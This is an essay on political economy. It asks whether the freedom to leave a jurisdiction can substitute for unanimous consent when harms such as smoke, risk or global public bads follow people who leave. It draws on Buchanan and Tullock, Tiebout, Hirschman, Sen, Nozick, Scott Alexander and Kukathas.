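# Spillovers and global public bads: when leaving cannot replace agreement

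## Why exit is offered in place of unanimous agreement

In political economy, exit means leaving a jurisdiction, club or provider for another one, or for none. It is usually contrasted with voice, which means trying to change a group's conduct by complaint, argument or vote. Some constitutional economists, who study how people would choose the rules for making later decisions together, have proposed that freedom to exit can serve much of the purpose of unanimous consent. On this view, nobody needs a veto over the rules if everyone can leave rules that harm them.

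The proposal assumes that people can escape a harm by leaving. Often they can, as when a resident who dislikes her town's taxes moves away and stops paying them. But smoke and infections cross borders, and someone who refuses to use an AI system can still suffer from what other people do with it. Economists call this a spillover, an effect of one jurisdiction's or group's choices on people outside it. The more a harm reaches people who have left or opted out, the less exit can replace agreement.

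James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the case for exit in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), as part of a theory of why a self-interested person would accept majority voting.

### The two costs of deciding together

In the book's sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock consider one person choosing a voting rule for one kind of public business, such as street repair. She does not yet know which decisions will come up or which side she will be on, and she chooses by weighing two costs.

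An external cost is a cost that one party's action, or a group's decision, puts on someone who did not agree to it. Under Buchanan and Tullock's definition, the person's net worth falls, but the law does not count this as a violation of any right she can defend, so she can neither stop the action nor claim compensation. A factory imposes an external cost when it dirties her laundry, and a majority imposes one when it taxes her for a service she doesn't want. Buchanan and Tullock thought their colleagues had given too little attention to the second kind. A decision cost is the time and bargaining effort needed to reach agreement.

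Both costs depend on how many people must agree before the group acts. If the group has N members and the rule requires Nₐ of them to agree, the external cost that person i expects, Cᵢ, falls as Nₐ rises. For the case Nₐ = 1, where any single member can commit the whole group, Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town that pays for its roads out of a property tax and mends any street when a resident asks. Each resident gets the full benefit of a smooth street and pays a small share of the bill, so everyone asks, and the town spends far too much on roads. Fewer such requests get through if two people must agree, and fewer still if three must. When all N must agree, the expected external cost is zero, because each person would veto any harm she wasn't compensated for.

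The expected decision cost, Dᵢ, runs the other way. It climbs slowly at first and then very steeply near unanimity. The rational chooser adds the two curves and picks the rule at the lowest point of the sum. Some invented figures for a group of 100 give the shape:

| Members who must agree | Expected external cost | Expected decision cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40 | 60 | 5 | 65 |
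| 60 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| 80 | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| 100 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

Here she would choose a rule requiring about 60 in 100 to agree. Their theory gives no special reason to prefer a bare majority of 51 per cent to 49, unless one of the curves has a kink in the middle. Different decisions also call for different rules. If the group could confiscate her house, the external cost stays high until nearly everyone must agree, so she will want something close to a veto.

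The reasoning holds only if a voter is unsure of her future place. If she expects to win some votes and lose others, she can accept some losses so that things get done, and everyone might agree to a rule that requires less than unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock concede that this has little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race or religion, where one bloc already dominates and can see that it will continue to.

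### What a veto buys, and what it costs

The book's next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, uses the example of an oil pool to explain why only unanimity brings the external cost to zero. Many owners hold drilling rights to the same pool, and each one's drilling imposes costs on the rest. They agree to limit drilling and to let a majority set the quotas. One owner, who has more modern equipment than his neighbours, may well prefer these quotas to unlimited drilling, but they aren't the limits that would serve him best, and he can't refuse them. Majority rule has reduced the external cost he bears but hasn't eliminated it.

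A veto would protect him, and it need not block every change that hurts somebody, because those who gain can compensate those who lose. Suppose a plant's smoke fouls the surrounding houses. The residents could pay a tax to subsidize a filter for the plant, and everyone could agree to the deal. If there were no such deal that everyone would accept, even when bargaining cost nothing, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that the externality was "only apparent and not real". This strong claim takes existing property rights as the starting point, so that in the example the people breathing the smoke pay to stop it, and it measures the harm by what they can afford to offer.

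But bargaining takes time and effort, which is the only reason the book gives for departing from unanimity. Under a unanimity rule, everyone else needs each voter's consent, so she can ask for the entire gain in exchange. A party that withholds a needed consent, often to get better terms, is called a holdout. The most stubborn voters then gain the most, and because haggling only divides a fixed gain, the effort is wasted from the group's point of view. Buchanan and Tullock think the losses from bargaining, including the agreements that never happen, might approach infinity in a group of any size.

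Buchanan and Tullock's eighth chapter, on the costs of decision-making, makes a point that matters for exit. A group of 51 people who must all agree and a group of 100 that decides by simple majority both need 51 assents. The second group will get them far more easily, because if one member of the emerging majority asks too much, the others can turn to one of the remaining 49. Buchanan and Tullock point to a zoning rule in some American towns, under which 20 per cent of the nearby owners can block an exception to the zoning plan, so four-fifths must go along with it. But a stubborn owner who gets a decent offer will hesitate to refuse, since he may not find enough other objectors to block the exception.

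Bargaining takes so much time and effort because the parties lack alternatives. In a competitive market, a buyer doesn't bother to haggle, because the seller has other customers and won't go below the going price. Citizens of a single government have no one else to deal with. For most of the chapter, Buchanan and Tullock assume that the individual must remain in the group, but they note that out-migration should never be ignored entirely, and they bring it in near the end.

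### The cost of moving as a ceiling

If several political units carry on the same activity, a person can choose among them by choosing where to live. In that case, they write, "the limit to damages expected must be the costs of migration". Say a town's decision costs a resident 100 and moving to another town costs her 20. She moves and loses 20. A neighbour for whom moving would cost 150 stays and loses 100. In general, a person loses the smaller of the damage from the decision and the cost of moving.

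The cost of moving also limits what a person will spend on bargaining. She will not spend 30 persuading her fellow citizens if she could move somewhere she likes better for 20. Decentralization therefore lowers both cost curves at once. Changing the voting rule cannot do this, because a more inclusive rule lowers one cost but raises the other.

Suppose the chooser in the invented group of 100 can leave at the outset, at a cost of 20, for a place where she expects no such costs. None of the five rules can then cost her more than 20, and the difference between the best and worst rules, which was 100 without exit, disappears. This goes beyond Buchanan and Tullock, who claim only that both costs fall, but it shows why exit looks like a substitute for consent. When the cost of leaving is low enough, how the group votes hardly matters to her. Exit also covers the case that gave the voting theory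 trouble, since a member of a permanent minority who expects to lose every vote can still leave.

Even when harms are purely local, leaving limits a resident's losses only if there is a better place to go, it will let her in, and she can take her wealth with her. Buchanan and Tullock expect free movement to spare people large and continuing capital losses, which seems right for a tenant but doubtful for a homeowner. If the town's decision has already cut the price of her house by a third, she bears that loss when she sells.

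They conclude that collective activity belongs in small units wherever possible. Agreement is easier to reach in a small unit because fewer people have to agree (a majority of 100 citizens is 51 people, a majority of 1,000 is 501), and having more units gives people more places to move to. They make an exception for externalities that extend beyond a small unit's borders, so the best size for a political unit has to be calculated separately.

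### Protecting the leaver and disciplining the group

Leaving protects the person who goes. It may also discipline the town or firm she leaves, because losing taxpayers or customers gives it a reason to improve, and then people who stayed benefit too. People often confuse these two effects. The ceiling on losses depends only on protection, so it would hold even if the town council never noticed that she had gone.

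Defenders of decentralization usually want it to give citizens a choice of jurisdictions and to make governments compete to keep them. *Clubs and Externalities*, an introduction to Buchanan's ideas from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, credits federalism with both effects. Buchanan extended the second idea to national governments, arguing that they have a stronger incentive to govern well if provinces may secede.

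Exit can protect the people who leave without improving what they leave. Albert Hirschman, the economist who popularised the terms "exit" and "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, began from such a case. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, he wanted to know why Nigeria's railways performed so poorly when trucks were competing with them. The businesses with the most to complain about had quickly moved their cargo to trucks, and the managers of the state-owned, subsidised railway didn't much care. The shippers had protected themselves, but the railway was no better and had lost the customers most likely to complain.

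### Tiebout's model and its fifth assumption

In a note to their passage on migration, Buchanan and Tullock credit the idea to George Stigler and Charles Tiebout, whose short article became its standard model. *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout 1956) responds to a problem posed by Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson. They held that no market can settle how much of a public good to supply, because a rational person will understate what the good is worth to her and hope to enjoy it while others pay (free riding). Tiebout replied that people reveal their preferences for local services by where they live. Each town offers a more or less fixed package of services and taxes, and households move to the package that suits them, much as shoppers go to a market where prices are already set. He made seven assumptions. Households can move freely, know what every town offers, and have many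 towns to choose from. Everyone lives on dividends, so jobs don't tie people to a place. Local services "exhibit no external economies or diseconomies between communities". Each town has a size at which its services cost least per head, and towns below that size try to attract people while towns above it do the reverse.

Tiebout's fifth assumption is that communities' public services do not affect other communities, but he does not claim that this is true. When he relaxes the assumption late in the article, he gives the examples of a town that gains when its neighbour sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when its neighbour polices badly. He thinks the problem is smaller where similar suburbs lie side by side. Where the effects are important enough, he says that "some form of integration may be indicated", and he mentions the state police and the FBI. Tiebout, whose model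 of exit is the best known, thus turns to a larger unit that decides for everyone inside it when a serious harm crosses the boundary between communities.

Later theorists found the model fragile even with the fifth assumption in place. In *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout*, Stiglitz (1982) extended the standard efficiency results for competitive markets to local public goods only under fairly restrictive assumptions. Bewley (1981) was harsher in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*. He built a rigorous version of the model that works, but observed that its assumptions make the local public goods "essentially private". When he generalised it, his examples had either no equilibrium or inefficient ones. Buchanan also seems to have had doubts. According to *The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs' and Tiebout's …*,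 a study of his unpublished comment on Tiebout, he regarded mobility as a source of inefficiency, which is a little at odds with his friendly note of 1962.

These criticisms concern whether a whole system of towns ends up efficient. Exit caps one person's loss under much weaker conditions. There must be at least one better town, the person must be able to afford the move, and the harm must not follow them there.

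### Which harms stay behind

Whether a harm follows someone who leaves depends partly on what kind of good or bad it is. A private good, such as a sandwich, can serve only one person at a time. A club good, usually illustrated by a swimming pool, is shared by members, who can keep outsiders out. More members lower the cost per head but eventually crowd the lanes, so a club has to choose the size of the pool and the number of members together. Street lighting is a local public good. It serves everyone on the street, whether or not they paid, but nobody in the next town.

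A public bad is the opposite of a public good. It harms everyone in an area, and one person's suffering from it doesn't reduce the harm to anyone else. An unlit, dangerous street is a local public bad, and a person can escape it by moving away. A global public bad affects the whole world, and the standard example is the loss of the ozone layer.

The Fraser Institute defends exit partly on the ground that externalities are "rarely global in nature", so people can usually move from places where external costs are high to places where they are lower. In *What are global public goods?*, Kaul and Mendoza partly agree. They say that few goods are global and public by nature, the ozone layer being one, and that most other global public goods became global through policy, as when governments lift trade barriers or let greenhouse gases build up. But a harm that governments could have kept from spreading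 is, once it has spread, as hard to move away from as one that is global by nature.

Hirschman used the term "public evils" for harms that people cannot escape by leaving. The cost of leaving does not limit how much a resident can lose from such harms. If she pays 20 to escape a loss of 100 but suffers the same loss where she arrives, she has lost 120.

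## The argument that leaving fails when the harm follows

A resident who knew that the harm would follow her would not pay the 20. She would stay and lose 100, and her right to leave would be worth nothing. Hirschman explained how people end up in this position in chapter 7 of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), where he asks why members sometimes stay in an organisation that is getting worse. A member of a community consumes its public goods and also helps to produce them, by paying for them, working on them or voting about them. When she leaves, she stops producing them but may go on consuming them.

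Hirschman's example is a parent who dislikes the public schools and sends her children to a private one. Her family still lives among people educated in the public schools, so it will be affected if the teaching there gets worse. Her departure may even make it worse, since the parents who care enough to leave are often the ones who would have complained. So it can be rational for her to stay if she expects that leaving would damage the schools, because she can't escape the effects. If she does leave, it makes sense to do so in protest and keep arguing for better schools from outside.

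Public evils work the same way. One member's public good can be another's public evil, and Hirschman gives the example of a plentiful supply of atomic bombs. A citizen who thinks her country's bombs make war more likely can resign from the weapons laboratory and stop helping to produce the danger, but she is still exposed to any war that follows.

Hirschman added the proviso that people can escape a public good or evil by leaving the community that provides it. A family that emigrates, for example, gets away from the old country's schools. The proviso holds when the harm ends at the community's border. It is doubtful for smoke, which may blow across the border after the family, and it fails for a global public bad, because a person would have to leave the whole world to escape it. A citizen who emigrates to escape her country's bombs stops paying for them, but a large enough war would reach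 her new country too, though some refuges might fare better than others.

### What is left of the ceiling

Buchanan and Tullock's ceiling on losses needs only a small change to allow for harms that follow people. Let D be the harm that a person suffers if she stays, and m the cost of moving. Let s be her residual exposure, the share of the harm that she still suffers after leaving, which runs from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). Staying costs her D and leaving costs her m + sD, so if she chooses well she loses the smaller of the two:

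loss = min(D, m + sD)

When s is 0, this is the original ceiling, and she never loses more than m. The table uses invented figures, with a moving cost of 20 throughout.

| Residual exposure (s) | Cost of leaving when D = 100 | Her loss when D = 100 | Her loss when D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 70 | 520 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 100 | 920 |
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 1,000 |

She moves only if the harm she escapes, (1 − s)D, exceeds the cost of moving. At an exposure of 0.9 and a harm of 100, moving would save her 10 and cost her 20, so she stays. If the harm rises to 1,000, moving saves her 100 and she goes, but she still loses 920: 900 in harm and 20 in moving costs. So when people leave a place, that doesn't show that leaving protects them very much.

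The last column matters most for large harms. If she has no residual exposure, her loss stays at 20 however badly the town behaves, but if she has any, her loss grows with the harm. Even if she escapes nine-tenths of the harm, so that s is 0.1, her loss is 30 when the harm is 100 and 1,020 when the harm is 10,000. Leaving can therefore protect people well enough from a small harm but leave them badly exposed to a much larger one of the same kind.

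Residual exposure also depends on where she goes. Suppose that moving ten miles from a smelter costs 20 and leaves her with 0.6 of a harm of 100, for a total loss of 80. Moving five hundred miles costs 60 and leaves her with 0.1 of the harm, for a total loss of 70, so the longer move is better. A person can therefore reduce her exposure to a regional harm by paying to move further away, but her exposure to a global public bad is 1 at every destination.

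The formula treats the harm as fixed, but it may grow when people leave. In Hirschman's school example, the harm can be larger after the most demanding parents go. A unanimity rule also protects only the people who have a vote. Once she has moved to the next town, she no longer has a veto, and the remaining members can all agree to a plan that sends the smoke her way.

When some of the harm follows her, she also has a reason to bargain again, which exit was supposed to make unnecessary. If half the harm follows her, leaving would cost her 70, so it is worth spending up to 70 to change her neighbours' minds. If all of it follows her, it is worth spending up to the full 100. The choice of voting rule matters to her again for the same reason.

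### A polluter that loses no residents

Buchanan (1996), in *Federalism and Individual Sovereignty*, gave a lot of weight to exit as a discipline on governments. He argued that the fear of losing the few citizens who are nearly ready to move is enough to restrain a government, and that this restraint also protects the many who would never think of moving.

The threat of leaving can restrain a government that does harm only if the people who might leave belong to it. When a factory in one town pollutes the air of the town downwind, a downwind family that moves away takes no taxes or votes from the town with the factory, and that town's council may never hear about the move. Similarly, neighbours harmed by a firm can't withdraw their custom if they never bought its products.

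Competition for residents can even reward the town for sending its smoke elsewhere. Brennan and Buchanan (1980) describe a similar problem with taxes in *The Power to Tax*. They assume that a government tries to collect as much revenue as it can beyond what it must spend on public goods, and they ask which taxes a citizen would allow when she helps write the constitution. A citizen of Bermuda would allow a tax on hotel rooms, because foreigners would pay most of it. If every country reasons this way, all their citizens may end up worse off than under a worldwide rule against such taxes. But a citizen can't choose "the tax constitution for the world". If her country alone gives up these taxes, she still pays other countries' taxes and gets nothing in return.

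The same reasoning applies to factory smoke as to the hotel tax. A town that keeps the factory's jobs and sends the smoke over its boundary can offer newcomers both good wages and clean air, so people will move there. This can happen without anyone intending harm. The town is serving its residents well, as competition is meant to make it do, but the people it harms live elsewhere.

Voice has one advantage when nobody can escape a harm, because all the critics remain. In Nigeria, by contrast, the railway customers most likely to complain switched to trucks. The downwind families have good reason to keep complaining, but they have no vote in the town that could do something about the harm.

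### What counts as a harm that follows

This argument needs a limit, because almost anything a group does affects somebody outside it. A factory dirties its neighbours' laundry, a dam upstream might burst, and a new shopping centre takes trade from shops in the next town. A religious community may be appalled by how people live on the other side of the river. The people affected could call each of these a spillover, and how many problems can be handled by letting people leave, without an agreement between groups, depends on which of them count.

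Physical damage is the easiest case. Smoke affects a person's lungs the same way whatever she thinks of the factory, and somebody can measure how much reaches her new house.

Imposed risk, such as living below a dam that might burst, is a harder case because in most years no disaster happens. The philosopher Robert Nozick took up the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of a minimal state based on individual rights. He asked why a society should forbid harmful acts instead of allowing them as long as the offender pays compensation. If people could break each other's arms and pay afterwards, everyone would live in fear, and those who were never attacked would get no compensation for it. Nozick saw this as a reason to prohibit such acts outright.

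Nozick could not extend the prohibition to every risk, because nearly everything people do has some chance of injuring someone. A theory of rights that forbids injuring people without their consent does not settle how much risk of injury they must accept. He argued that people may ban an activity that is too risky to them, but must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. If an epileptic may not drive, the people made safer by the ban owe him something towards the cost of other transport.

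The difficulty is fundamental to Nozick's theory. Hugh LaFollette's *Why Libertarianism Is Mistaken* quotes him as saying that "no moral balancing act can take place among us", so that nobody may use one person for another's benefit without her consent. Read strictly, this would require a town to get the consent of everyone downstream before building the dam. Exit was supposed to replace this kind of unanimous agreement among the people affected. Allowing compensation loosens the requirement, but nobody can compensate people who drown when the dam bursts. The town could pay people in advance for bearing the risk, but it would have to find them all and agree on a price, and some could hold out for more.

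To calculate the effect of leaving, we can treat a risk as a harm equal to its expected loss. A 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 counts as a harm of 100. Residual exposure is the share of that chance that a person still faces after moving. A family that moves uphill from the dam has a residual exposure close to 0.

Lost trade raises the opposite problem, because counting it as a harm would extend the argument too far, to ordinary competition. A shopkeeper whose customers drive to a new shopping centre is poorer, did not agree to the change and has no legal claim. His loss fits Buchanan and Tullock's definition of an external cost quite well. But economists usually distinguish such losses from smoke because they work through prices, and his former customers largely gain what he loses, in the form of cheaper or better goods, whereas smoke doesn't benefit the people who breathe it.

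Another reason to set these losses apart is that exit itself causes them. When families leave a town, house prices fall and fewer taxpayers share its debts. Brennan and Buchanan note that newcomers can cause such losses too, by competing away the extra income that residents earn from living in a favoured place. If these losses counted as harms that needed the consent of those who bear them, nobody could move without the consent of both the town she left and the town she joined. A defender of exit therefore has to exclude lost trade from the harms that need consent, and so, for consistency, does anyone who uses spillovers to argue against exit. The exclusion is somewhat harsh, since a shopkeeper may mind losing his business much more than he minds smoke.

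That leaves moral objection to how other people live. A person can object to anything others do, at any distance, and moving away does not relieve the objection.

### If every objection counts

The economist Amartya Sen showed how much trouble such objections cause in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). His example has two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. The first man, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The second man, who is lewd, would most like the prude to have to read it, would next like to read it himself, and thinks leaving it unread would be a waste.

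Sen asked for two things that sound harmless. Each man should decide whether he reads the book when the alternative is that nobody does, and if both men prefer one outcome to another, society should prefer it too (economists call this the Pareto principle). The prude would rather leave the book unread than read it, so nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. The lewd man would rather read it than leave it unread, so the lewd man reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so the prude reading it ranks above the lewd man reading it. Each of the three outcomes ranks below another, so none is best.

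The circle arises because each man has preferences about what the other reads. Giving each man his own island doesn't help, because the prude can keep the book off his island but still minds the lewd man reading it anywhere else. His residual exposure is therefore 1 wherever he lives. This gives defenders of exit a serious objection to the argument about spillovers. If disapproval counts as harm, then every practice that anyone dislikes is a global public bad, and exit can't settle disputes over it. The old quarrels about religion and sex would return, with each side claiming that the other's spillovers harm it.

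Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, described this danger in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He contrasts two versions of the rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. The strict version counts little besides violence and theft as harm. The loose version adds indirect harms to the moral fabric of society, and Alexander admits that some of these are real. If more people get cancer where cigarette billboards are up, for example, it is hard to say that they simply chose to smoke. Yet he complains that once a society accepts the loose version, the arguments never end. One citizen can demand a ban on gay marriage, claiming that it will spread disease, and another can demand a ban on religious schools, claiming that their pupils will grow up to commit hate crimes.

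In his essay *Politics and Meddlesome Preferences* (1986), Buchanan proposed a way to keep some objections out of politics. By "meddlesome" he meant preferences about how other people behave. He warned people who would use politics to restrict others' habits that their own habits might be next. In an invented example, one of three neighbours gambles, one hunts and one drinks. Each pastime is worth 10 to the person who enjoys it, and each of the other two would gain 2 from a ban. If they vote on each pastime separately, every ban passes two to one. Each neighbour then loses 10 and gains 4, so all three would do better to agree beforehand not to hold such votes.

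The case depends on the numbers, though. If each neighbour would gain 8 from stopping each of the others' pastimes, each gains 16 from the bans and loses 10, so all three should welcome them. Buchanan's reasoning protects habits that other people mildly dislike, but it gives less protection against someone who thinks her neighbour is committing a grave wrong. It would also allow a light dusting of soot as readily as gambling that the neighbours mildly disapprove of, because it considers how strong an objection is and not whether the objection is to damage or to the conduct itself.

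A more direct test is whether the effect would remain if the person never found out about its cause. Smoke injures people who have never heard of the factory, and a dam can drown someone who didn't know it was there. The prude's suffering would end if he believed the lewd man had burned the book. On this test, physical damage and risk follow people who leave, while distress from disapproval depends on their own beliefs about what others are doing.

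Some cases are hard to classify. Fear of the dam depends on knowing about it, but it responds to a danger that would exist anyway. Alexander's billboard passes the test as a harm because it can change people's habits without their noticing, and so would many of the indirect harms he worried about. People also disagree about how much other people's conduct affects them. *The externality lens*, a post on the blog Interfluidity, suggests that this disagreement may explain some of the political divide between city and country, since people in crowded places rightly see that what their neighbours do affects them.

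The distinction between harm and disapproval holds up in principle, but people will still present their disapproval as a risk, and someone has to judge whether the claimed danger is real. This is easier for a dam, which engineers can inspect, than for the moral fabric of society. Defenders of exit are right that a loose enough idea of spillover would justify restricting every freedom, but that doesn't mean nobody can identify a real spillover such as smoke.

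### How defenders of exit answer

Most defenders of exit accept that some harms follow people who leave. In *Foot Voting, Decentralization, and Development* (2018), Ilya Somin, a law professor who calls moving for better government "foot voting", writes that some problems are so large that only a national government can handle them. Some may need international cooperation, and he calls global warming "an obvious example". But he thinks such problems are fewer than people suppose. Switzerland, Denmark and New Zealand run their own health care and schools without obvious trouble, and each is smaller than many American states.

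Somin also disputes the fear of a race to the bottom, in which governments attract business by letting it pollute. A government that wants revenue must attract workers as well as firms, and many workers, especially well-paid ones, care about clean air. He adds that American states and other regional governments have often protected the environment sooner than central governments did. This is a good reply when the pollution stays within the government's territory, but it does not apply when a factory's smoke blows over the boundary, because the government is not trying to attract the people who breathe it.

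Somin's main reason for preferring foot voting to the ballot also loses its force when the harm follows the person who leaves. A voter has a tiny chance of deciding an election and so has little reason to study the issues. A person choosing where to live decides the outcome herself, so she takes the trouble to learn about her options. But with a global public bad, her choice determines only where she lives. Whether she moves or stays, she affects the size of the harm about as little as a single voter does, and she has just as little reason to learn about it. Somin concedes the argument for large-scale harms but disputes how much of politics they take up.

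Buchanan would set a strong but limited central government above the competing states. In the ideal federation of his 1996 paper, the centre protects people and property, keeps the whole economy open and guarantees everyone's right to move between states. Any other government functions fall to the states, which compete for residents. He thinks individuals are best protected in the middle of the range from fully independent states to a single all-powerful government, so more decentralisation isn't always better. This is why he wanted a stronger centre for Europe in the 1990s and a weaker one for the United States.

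It is less clear where smoke belongs in this scheme. Buchanan defines coercion to include having "to submit to things others do to you" without your agreement, and breathing a neighbouring state's smoke seems to qualify. If protecting people and property covers smoke, the minimal central government must decide how much each state may emit, which gives it a say over most of industry. If it doesn't, the matter is left to the states, and the downwind state has nobody to appeal to.

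Brennan and Buchanan met the same difficulty in 1980. They describe a limiting case in which free movement makes limits on taxation unnecessary, but like Tiebout they have to assume there are no spillovers. They also discuss the standard economic theory of federalism, which assigns each task to a government at least large enough to contain its spillovers. For a global public bad, that government would have to cover the whole world. They complain that the theory sets a minimum size for the government but no maximum, so it offers no defence against a central government that grows too large.

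They accept that spillovers make small governments inefficient, but argue that a central government with the power to tax is also dangerous. Buchanan repeated in 1996 that this danger can justify leaving a task to smaller governments even if the centre could in theory do it better. The argument is persuasive for harms that people can live with, such as a modest amount of drifting smoke or a park that too many outsiders use. It becomes less persuasive as the harm grows, because a government that overtaxes everyone is still better than many disasters.

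Nozick's answer, in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, is a "framework for utopia". People form whatever communities they like, with rules as strict as they like, and anyone may leave. Nozick saw that some communities might invade others or have disputes they could not settle peacefully, so he allowed for a central authority to stop the invasions and judge the disputes. He said little about what form it should take. Still, a community harmed by another's dam or smoke could bring its case to this authority, which would have to address the question about risk that Nozick's theory of rights had left open.

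Alexander gives the most detailed account of what the common authority must do. He imagines a wizard who reveals a new archipelago, where any group of like-minded people can found a colony. The wizard soon needs a united government. It bans war between the islands and stops communities from emitting enough carbon to threaten the others, by military force if necessary. It lets each community decide how much outside media to admit, but it gives a free ticket to anyone who wants to leave and makes sure that every child learns about the other islands. It also taxes parents who move to an island for its schools and leave once their children have grown up. Alexander thus concedes the argument about spillovers, since he relies on exit to settle how people live on each island but on a common government to deal with what passes between islands.

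A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *why i think archipelago is the worst post on slate star*, objects that the wizard brings in a government that solves every problem that arises. The complaint is fair for spillovers. The islanders still have to settle how much carbon is too much, how to divide the cuts among the islands and what to do if the united government gets it wrong. They cannot settle these questions by changing islands, only by deciding together under some rule about who must agree. Alexander's islanders have a wizard to start them off. Without one, they would face Buchanan and Tullock's choice between voting rules, and moving away would no longer limit the harm a bad rule could do them.

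Alexander himself doubts that exit works well even for harms that people can escape by moving. Americans can choose among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few move for political reasons, because property, jobs, family and friends keep them where they are. "What if we held an exit rights party, and nobody came?" he asks. He thinks moving is hard for most people, so exit would protect them less than its defenders hope, even if their residual exposure were zero.

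The political theorist Chandran Kukathas comes closest to rejecting the need for a common authority. His book *The Liberal Archipelago* describes a free society as a set of competing and overlapping jurisdictions, with no authority ranked above another. Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that the islands are the associations people form, each with its own rules, and the sea is the liberal society around them, in which anyone may leave one island for another or start a new one. According to Kavalski's 2005 review of the book, Kukathas thinks liberalism should explain how these communities can coexist rather than make them alike. He does, however, leave room for some kind of state, according to *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), a review in the Mises Review.

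Kukathas examined the weaknesses of such an arrangement in a later essay, *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (2009). He imagines a "Federation of Liberty" whose communities may not attack one another but may treat their own members as they please. Some hold members in debt bondage or slavery, and outsiders may not invade to free them. Victims can appoint agents, but the agents have no right to inspect a community's premises or records to find out whether it has any victims. Because these victims cannot leave, exit does not protect them even when there are no spillovers.

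The federation would have trouble with spillovers too. It defines aggression as starting "the use or threat of physical violence" against someone's person or property. An artillery shell clearly qualifies, but it is doubtful whether smoke does, or a dam that its owners sincerely believe is safe. And if agents may not inspect a community that they suspect of keeping slaves, a downstream town could hardly insist on inspecting the dam, so it would have to wait until a flood to act. The libertarian philosopher J. C. Lester criticises Kukathas for giving no coherent account of aggression. Such an account is most needed for spillovers, because it would determine which ones a community may defend itself against.

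Kukathas contrasts the federation with a "Union of Liberty", which enforces freedom inside every community as well as between them. He argues that such a union needs a single authority with a single understanding of what liberty requires, and that communities that understand it differently must give way. His argument concerns freedom within communities, but disputes about spillovers present the same choice. If the upstream town decides for itself whether its dam is safe, the downstream town has no protection. If the downstream town decides and may enforce its decision, any town that fears its neighbour may attack it. A judge with power over both towns avoids both problems, but is a superior authority of the kind the archipelago was meant to do without.

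## Formal models of spillovers and of who must agree

If smoke from one town settles on a second, a judge with power over both is enough to settle the dispute. If the smoke drifts on to a third town, the judge needs power over that town too. Economists have built models to try to work out how far such authority should extend. In these models, a few simplified actors have stated costs and benefits, and the result follows by arithmetic.

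### How far the deciding group should reach

Near the end of their chapter on the costs of decision-making, Buchanan and Tullock propose that a group should take in another jurisdiction as long as the spillovers from leaving it out do more harm than the extra trouble of deciding with it. In their example, a family's decision about elementary schooling matters most to the family, then to the neighbours, then to the city and the state, and in a remote way even a family in Oregon affects one in North Carolina. Some invented figures show where the group should stop growing.

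| Who decides | Spillover cost that remains | Decision cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Neighbourhood | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| City | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| State | 3 | 40 | 43 |
| Country | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Here the city should decide. Moving the decision from the neighbourhood to the city reduces spillovers by 12 and raises decision costs by 10, but moving it on to the state would reduce spillovers by only 5 more and raise decision costs by another 25. The rule therefore leaves some harm in place, because removing it would raise decision costs by more than the harm avoided.

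If a global public bad does enough harm, the rule calls for a group of nearly everyone, and agreement is hardest to reach in a group that large. Buchanan and Tullock add that agreement is harder among people who differ. Strangers bargain harder because they can't guess each other's limits. They also fear each other's decisions more, so they want something close to a veto, but that would make agreement too hard to reach. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that mixed societies should decide fewer things collectively, and that Sweden can sensibly do together what India, Switzerland or the United States should leave to private arrangement. The world is more mixed than any of these countries, so Buchanan and Tullock's advice for diverse groups conflicts with their rule about spillovers when a serious harm covers the whole world.

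In 1969 Mancur Olson, an economist who studied why groups fail to act on shared interests, proposed a related principle called fiscal equivalence. Each collective good should have its own government, whose boundary matches the area the good reaches, so that the people who benefit are the ones who pay. If the good reaches beyond the boundary, the government supplies too little of it because it ignores the people outside. If the good reaches only some of the people inside, the rest have no reason to pay and may vote it down even when it is worth having. Olson's principle therefore sets both a minimum and a maximum size for a government. Brennan and Buchanan complained that the standard theory did not do this. Taken literally, the principle would require a world authority solely for the ozone layer.

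Rothenberg (1970), in *Local Decentralization and the Theory of Optimal Government*, saw two problems with giving every public function a separate jurisdiction. Each jurisdiction would need its own legislature, officials and courts, even though these could easily handle related functions too. Voters would also lose the chance to trade a concession on one subject for one on another. Such trades matter for spillovers because an upwind town with no interest of its own in cutting smoke might still cut it in return for cleaner water.

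Rothenberg also thought that no set of boundaries was likely to be best by every criterion. Small, uniform neighbourhoods leave the fewest people outvoted. Larger units contain more of the spillovers, and they can include both rich and poor, which matters if the public wants to redistribute income. He guessed that services cost least to run in units of moderate size.

He then modelled a city in which leaving itself does the damage. Some better-off residents move to a suburb where few people need welfare and taxes are lower, and poorer newcomers from outside the region take their places. The city now has less income to tax and more people to support. It raises its tax rate, which drives out residents who were barely willing to stay, and the process repeats until the people who remain dislike the suburbs too much to go, or the city will not risk raising taxes again. Meanwhile the suburb uses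 zoning to keep poorer households out, and it can veto a merger with the city, so the people who left can block the agreement that would reunite the two groups. However, these losses come through taxes rather than physical harm such as air pollution, and a defender of exit could set them aside along with the shopkeeper's lost trade.

### When separate decisions beat a single one

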